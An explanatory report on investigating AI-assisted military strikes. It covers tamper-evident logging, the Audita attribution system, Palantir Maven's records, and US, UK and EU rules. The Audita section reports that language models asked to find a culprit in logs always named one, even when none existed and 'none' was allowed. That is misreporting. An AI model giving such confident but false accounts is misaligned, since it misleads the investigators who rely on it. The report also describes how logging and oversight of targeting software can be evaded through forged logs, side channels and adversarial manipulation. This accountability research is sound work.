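A log is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. Cryptography can expose such edits, though it cannot prevent them. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash. A system can combine the hashes of an hour's entries into one, mix in the previous hour's result, and send the new result to somebody outside the command. That person can later check whether anyone has altered the entries, without needing to read them in the meantime.

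Du and Chen's Audita works on this principle. Each agent signs its messages with a private key, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect each message should have. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator hold the same combined hash. After an accident, Audita sets aside messages whose effects never reached the outcome, grades the others by Halpern's definition of a cause, and reruns the events without each supposed cause to confirm that the harm would not have happened.

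To test the value of the signatures, Du and Chen made the same forgeries in a signed record and in an unsigned copy. The forgeries caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 trials with the unsigned copy, but did not change the verdict with the signed record. Deleted messages are a harder problem because no method can recover them. When messages are missing, Audita gives a range for each agent's responsibility, and this range included the true value in all 450 deletion tests.

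Audita was also better than most rival methods at identifying causes. When teams of language models failed to solve school maths problems, its error in identifying the cause was 0.16, where zero is perfect. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.59. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita never named one, while language models always did, although the instructions allowed them to answer "none". An inquiry that asks a language model to find the culprit from its logs should therefore expect it to name one even if there is none.

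Audita scored perfectly on simulated robot accidents, but the right answers followed the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. The score therefore shows that the program calculates correctly but doesn't show whether the theory is correct. On the smallest of the three language models, a rival method did better than Audita.

#### Would it work for targeting?

Audita's advantage depends on replay. On 184 logs of events nobody could rerun, it identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. In a strike, the steps nobody can rerun are the human decisions, which are usually the ones in dispute.

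The system also captures only what passes through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside that channel, the system missed about 0.16 of the responsibility, though it assigned none of it to the wrong agent. An inquiry into a strike could miss more, because officers in an operations room talk to each other constantly.

A signature shows which key approved a target, but if three reviewers share a login, it does not show which of them gave the approval. An insider with a valid key can also arrange events so that an innocent agent's message becomes a real cause of the harm. Du and Chen had an insider do this in 600 trials, and it worked every time, although Audita still found that the innocent agent had broken no rule. That finding depends on the rules. When Du and Chen changed only the rules, the causes stayed the same but the verdict on who was culpable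 changed in 70% of cases.

Calculation time is a smaller worry. It doubles with each additional possible cause, so if eight causes take a second, 20 take a little over an hour, which is acceptable for an inquiry. Du and Chen have not tried Audita on physical robots or on any system in commercial use.

### An invented log

Suppose that a missile destroys a clinic that a military database lists as an ammunition store. The log contains these entries:

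| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:02 | Program version 4.2, with a threshold of 0.70, reads the site's record: "ammunition store", last checked in 2019 |
| 08:02 | The program scores the site 0.74 and recommends it |
| 08:15:00 | The reviewer's screen shows a map, the label and the score; the 2019 date is on a closed tab |
| 08:15:41 | The reviewer approves the site without opening the tab or the previous day's satellite picture |
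| 08:40 | The commander approves a list of 40 sites, which does not mention the program |
| 09:30 | The missile hits |
| 11:05 | A database editor changes the label to "clinic" |

Engineers replay the program 100 times and get a score of 0.74 every time. When they change the date of the last check to the previous day, the score stays the same, so it doesn't depend on how old a record is. When they add the new satellite picture, the score falls to 0.31.

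| Possible conclusion | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| The program recommended the clinic | Yes |
| The program malfunctioned | Nothing suggests it |
| The new picture would have stopped the recommendation | Yes |
| The reviewer never saw the new picture | Only that they did not open it in this system |
| The reviewer trusted the score | Unknown; they may have remembered the site from earlier work |
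| Somebody tried to hide the mistake | No; the 11:05 edit may be a routine correction, and the 08:02 entry preserves the old label |

It is harder to establish whether the clinic would have survived without the recommendation, and the entries for this one strike are not enough to do so. Suppose the unit's other logs show that its reviewers approved 190 of 200 recommended sites, or 95%. During an outage, they reviewed 60 similar sites without the program and approved 24, or 40%. The probability of necessity is then (0.95 − 0.40) / 0.95, or about 0.58, which just meets a "more likely than not" standard. But perhaps the outage fell on a quiet day, when reviewers had more time to study the images. If they would have approved 50% of the sites on a busy day, the probability drops to about 0.47, which is below the standard.

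The log also improves the interview. An investigator can ask the reviewer what they thought the score took into account and why they did not open the picture, instead of asking whether they relied on the software.

### What Palantir says its platform logs

Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published a description of what Maven logs. The closest substitute is the documentation for Foundry, Palantir's commercial data platform. CSIS quotes an unpublished Palantir document that describes the Maven Smart System as "powered by the Palantir Platform", so Maven may well keep similar logs, but the military's version could record more or less.

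Palantir's *Audit logs* states that Foundry records who did what, when and where, including which data the platform loaded for a user. That would cover part of what the operator did, although they may not have read every file it loaded. According to Palantir's *Monitor audit logs*, the logging system only adds entries and tightly restricts access to the archive. Palantir will help a customer remove data for legal reasons, so an investigator would want to know whether anyone had requested this. *Foundry*, a thread on Palantir's user forum, mentions additional features for recording changes to the data itself, Edit History and Action Logs.

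The language-model tools have their own records. Palantir's *AIP observability* describes tracing a request through each function and model, reading the prompts, and viewing the past 30 days of history. For one of these tools, Palantir's *AIP Logic metrics* lists a complete run history of only seven days. These may be limits on what a user can display, and the underlying logs may last longer. If they are limits on storage, they are much too short, because the military first accepted in late 2024, months after the al-Qaim strike, that the strike had probably killed civilians.

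Palantir has promised more than this. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* describes a demonstration of the company's military AI platform, which was supposed to create a secure digital record of the entire operation. AI News adds that every response would keep links to the data behind it. CSIS dates the demonstration to 2023 and notes that it showed planned features. If Maven had such a record that staff could search by February 2024, Central Command should have been able to answer the question about al-Rawi.

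### Storage, secrecy and surveillance

The objection that these records would take up too much storage is mostly weak. Airwars cites the former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If each decision came with 100 megabytes of pictures, text and settings, a full day would take up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Mahale expects half of his requirements to add almost no data. The language model's probabilities would need much more space. At four bytes each, storing 100,000 probabilities for every token would take 400 megabytes for a 1,000-token summary. A system could keep the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, or keep none, and Mahale accepts that this would make the results less precise but still possible to obtain. He has estimated these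 effects by reasoning and has not measured them.

Security is a more serious concern, because a complete log puts in one place what an enemy would most like to know, including which sources feed the software and what it looks for. Palantir advises customers to treat audit logs as sensitive and to limit who can read them. This is a strong reason not to publish logs, but a weak reason not to keep them, since armed forces already keep target folders with many of the same secrets. They can also give an outsider a combined hash of the log entries without revealing the entries themselves.

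The effect of logging on operators is harder to predict. Reviewers who know that the system times them may leave files open to look careful. They may also avoid opening a doubtful picture because the log would later prove that they had seen it, which would make the decision worse. Promising not to use the record for discipline, as safety boards do, might reduce this behavior. A log can also protect operators by showing that the screen never displayed the fact they are accused of ignoring.

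The most difficult objection is that a log can prove that someone clicked, but not that they exercised judgement. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrating how to turn a detection in Maven into a proposed target: "left click, right click, left click". Those clicks would produce the same log whether the person had studied the site for a week or was working through a queue.

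Designers can capture more of a reviewer's judgement by having reviewers record their own opinion and confidence before the software's score appears, as volunteers did in the robot experiment. But this takes time for every target, and armed forces buy this software largely to save time. Designers can also require a written reason, but by the hundredth target many reviewers will be pasting in the same sentence. Patterns across many decisions are harder to fake. A reviewer who rejects one site in five, and opens more pictures for the doubtful ones, is probably exercising judgement. One who approves 200 in a row at 20 seconds each probably isn't. But these patterns only show a reviewer's habits, and the reviewer may have departed from them on the target under investigation.

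## Rules for keeping, preserving and disclosing the evidence

As of December 2026, no military rule in force appears to require all the records an investigator would need to assess software's role in a strike, or to require investigators to ask about AI. Several rules impose a general duty to investigate or document, but they let the armed forces decide what to record.

### The duty to investigate

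The broadest duty comes from the law of war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of the most serious violations and bring them before a court. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a response to the Minab strike, describes governments' wider duty to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute violations by their own forces. An attacker must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If the people who did this relied on a program's recommendation, an investigator has to examine the program to judge whether they did enough. But the law does not specify what records of this verification armed forces must keep.

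The duty also applies only to suspected violations, and many lethal errors are not violations. A prosecutor could therefore close a case that an engineer would still want to investigate.

In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published 16 guidelines on investigating violations of the law of war. Under these guidelines, armed forces should record their operations and preserve evidence at the scene even before anyone makes an allegation. A suspected war crime calls for a criminal investigation, while an administrative one may be enough for other violations. Investigators should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. The guidelines are not binding, and a military could follow the advice on recording by keeping its cockpit video and radio traffic but discarding its software's recommendations.

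In Europe, relatives can sometimes enforce a duty to investigate in court. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, and the strike killed many civilians. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life obliged Germany to investigate, and found that its prosecutors had done so adequately. If a strike relied on software and prosecutors did not obtain the logs, judges applying that standard could ask why, though the court has no jurisdiction over American forces.

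### American and British rules

The Pentagon's main rule on civilian harm is Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, which sets out how commands should assess reports that an operation hurt civilians. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the policy was still intact "on paper" in mid-2026, but that the resources for carrying it out had shrunk drastically. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but needed Congress to change the law first. The instruction does not appear to require assessors to ask about AI. That would be consistent with Airwars' finding that hundreds of completed assessments did not cover the technology used to choose targets.

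Directive 3000.09 gets more public attention, although it covers only weapons. President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 allowed 90 days for rewriting it, until September 3. No new version had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) calls the department "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

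More of the rules may change soon. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that the same memorandum cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover software that makes recommendations. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Such documents could show engineers how developers had built a model, but not what it recommended on a particular occasion. Mahale finds the same gap in European law, which requires a general description of the system but not a record of how its parts interacted in a given case.

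It is also unclear how much the principle still matters. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The label that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts on AI-generated intelligence has the narrower purpose of alerting the reader. No public rule appears to require a command to copy it into a target folder or strike order. Section 6602 of the 2026 defense act provides for tracking how well intelligence agencies' AI performs and documenting its limitations, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Like the Patriot's operational tests, such documents could show what an agency knew about a weakness before anyone died.

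The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to keep adequate records of their decisions. This clearly includes a decision to approve a strike, but it may not include a recommendation that a reviewer rejected or a picture that nobody opened. Investigators need records of those too.

Britain's closest equivalent to the American AI policies is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires teams to assess its ethical risks, and these assessments would be useful to an investigator. But JSP 936 is internal policy rather than law, and it does not appear to require a board of inquiry to examine AI after a death.

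| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers software that only recommends? | Must an inquiry ask about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-of-war duty to investigate | Binding | Yes, if someone suspects a violation | No |
| 2019 guidelines | Not binding | Not specifically | No |
| Instruction 3000.17 | Intact on paper in mid-2026 | Indirectly, through civilian harm | Apparently not |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text presumably in force; rewrite overdue | No | No |
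| "Traceable" principle | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Label on AI-generated intelligence | One agency's practice | Only that agency's products | No |
| JSP 936 (UK) | Apparently in force | Yes | Apparently not |

### The European Union's rules for civilian AI

The EU's AI Act is more specific about logs. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Mahale, whose reading of the act is one researcher's, picks out these duties:

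- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must keep the design documents for ten years.
- Article 21 lets a government authority demand the logs if it gives reasons.
- Article 73(6) requires a provider to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

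The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same platform to a bank and an army, the act can cover the bank's use but not the army's.

A military could still borrow a rule like Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act, which would be useful in a case like Minab. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven, and in the same year the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal. Both changes may have been sensible, but unless somebody first saved a copy of the system as it was on February 28, engineers can no longer rerun that version. The European rule might not have prevented this, because it restricts only alterations that a provider makes while investigating, and only until the provider informs the authorities.

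Six months is too short a time to keep logs of strikes. Logs from the Minab strike could have been deleted by August 28, 2026, almost three weeks before the UN mission published its findings. A better rule would set an initial period long enough for reports of civilian deaths to arrive, and would suspend deletion as soon as anyone made such a report.

The European rule also lets the provider decide most of what the logs contain. The act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Mahale checked whether a technical standard would specify the rest. The European Commission asked for the standard to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", which only points back to the act. A draft standard on logging was out for consultation until August 20, 2026, but the public cannot read it.

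In July 2026 the EU postponed the logging rule from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because the standards were late. The duty to investigate serious incidents still took effect in August 2026 as planned. For the 16 months in between, a provider must investigate the causes of an incident but doesn't have to keep the log that might reveal them. Armed forces are in much the same position under the law of war, except that nobody has set a date for their logging duty to begin.

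### What civil aviation does differently

Civil aviation has mandatory recorders and independent investigators. In the United States, large airliners must carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. After a crash, the airline must preserve the recorders, the wreckage and its own documents until the National Transportation Safety Board takes them. The board is independent of the airlines, manufacturers and aviation regulator. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

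The civilian board publishes its findings but may not release the cockpit audio, and people who sue for damages cannot use its report as evidence. Military safety boards also protect witnesses, but by keeping much more of the investigation secret. The civilian rules show that investigators can protect the people involved and still explain publicly what happened.

The board has also examined military aircraft. In January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Tests of similar helicopters showed that their altimeters could display an altitude 80 to 130 feet too low. The Army took part in the investigation, and the board, which is civilian, published the results. The case is only a weak precedent for opening a targeting file to outsiders, because the flight involved no enemy and no secret sources.

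These protections are much weaker when the state that fired the missile also runs the inquiry. On January 8, 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Annex 13 assigns the investigation to the country where the aircraft crashed, so Iran ran the inquiry. It reported that an air-defence crew had not realigned its equipment after moving, which made the airliner appear to come from a different direction. It also reported that the operator had fired without permission. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, complained that Iran had not provided the evidence to support this account.

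The airliner's recorders could not settle the matter because the crucial decisions were made at the missile launcher. An equivalent recorder for targeting software would have to be in the operations room, and someone outside the force that fired would need the right to read it.

### What Congress has proposed

The bills in Congress would create some of these records but would not give an outside body the power to investigate a strike. According to Liang, the Senate committee's 2027 version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, would require systems to maintain records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions, and one by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand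 would require documents and audits for AI with serious consequences.

The House version is less detailed but would fill a gap in the present rules. It would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including Maven, and require such systems to be auditable and traceable. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls the extension a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-driven process, from detection to attack, as a weapon system. It argues this more for the sake of doctrine and training than accountability, but treating the process as a weapon system could also produce the test records that the directive now requires only for weapons.

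Just Security's main criticism is that most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures and operational incidents, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm or excessive reliance on a system. A repository of failures might therefore have no entry for the Vincennes or Minab if the software worked as designed in both cases.

The Senate committee's term "target selection data" may also leave out records of what people did with the software's output. Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If they did, an investigator would most want to see the warnings and the names of those who bypassed them, but the term might not cover either.

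None of the Senate bills covers investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. The Pentagon's testing office, which would check the systems beforehand, faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, according to Liang. The House and Senate have to agree on a joint text, which usually passes in December or January. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards.

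In June, Senator Gallego (2026) also asked Hegseth directly how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from AI recommendations, and which civilian-harm staff were assigned to deal with such systems. He probably would not have needed to ask the second question if a published rule assigned that work to anyone.

One of the Pentagon's most specific public statements came from a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer submitted a sworn declaration in the case about the government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Just Security, he stated that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. An investigator would therefore have to establish what both Grok and Claude contributed to a particular target. A sworn statement is better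 evidence than a press interview, but in both cases the Pentagon chose what to disclose.

### Proposals from outside Congress

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. The campaign group Article 36 urged them to use a 2026 treaty conference to move towards negotiating a legal agreement on these weapons. It also asked them to give specific attention to AI-led targeting. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover a system like Maven.

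In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI in general, which dozens of other states have endorsed. It asks states to ensure that their own defence personnel can audit the data sources and design documents. The declaration is voluntary and gives outsiders no access.

After the Minab strike, Human Rights Watch called on the United States to publish the findings and on Congress to hold a hearing that covered the role of AI. A hearing could address policy questions that a command investigation might leave out, such as who decided how many targets to attack on the first day. But without the logs, members of Congress would have to rely on what officials told them.

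The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed, in earlier work on "war torts", that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not they acted unlawfully. Families would not have to prove that software, an analyst or a commander was responsible. Compensation would help them much sooner than a causal inquiry could, but it might also make an inquiry less likely, since a government that had already paid would have one less reason to find out what went wrong.

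### Secrecy and operational risk

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon's position that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Commanders who answer for a system still need to know what it did.

The more serious objection to disclosure is that it could help an enemy hide from a program, or imitate the signs it is designed to detect so that it recommends a friendly unit or a school as a target. Gallego also asked about this danger, but he treated foreign manipulation as a reason to examine the systems more carefully before using them.

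Most of what the public needs to know about one strike is less sensitive than the program's thresholds and sources. For Minab, the Pentagon could say whether Maven recommended the school itself, when someone had last checked the school's record and how long the final reviewer had it open. Iran probably couldn't exploit those answers.

Automatic logging need not delay an attack, and investigators can read the logs later. Logs are also more necessary in a fast campaign, because reviewers will remember less about each target. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that civilian protections designed for counter-insurgency would work in a war with a country like China, where events would move much faster. He may be right about checks that delay an attack.

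Reviewers with security clearances can examine evidence that the public cannot see, as GAO's staff did with the Patriot's programs. But without a legal right to the records, they depend on whoever controls them, as Binskin did when he reviewed the World Central Kitchen attack. Cleared reviewers would need that right, and permission to say publicly if anyone withheld records.

Redaction is also workable. The US military published redacted reports on the Vincennes and Kunduz, and The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 civilian harm assessments after suing for them. But the organisation under investigation usually decides what to remove. The censors of the Vincennes report may only have wanted to protect the data link, but their deletions hid the reused track number, a possible cause of the error.

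An independent judge or security-cleared reviewer could decide how much secret evidence to disclose. In American criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 already lets judges approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. In an investigation of a lethal error, the judge or reviewer could read the whole file and check that the summary still explained the error.

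Militaries also refuse to comment while an investigation is open, as the Pentagon has done over Minab. Early silence is useful because witnesses who read each other's accounts may adjust their own. But the Pentagon can keep an investigation open indefinitely. Under Annex 13, civil investigators must aim for a final report within 12 months and, if they miss that date, issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. If the Pentagon followed the same rule, it would have to publish either its report on Minab or a progress statement by February 28, 2027.
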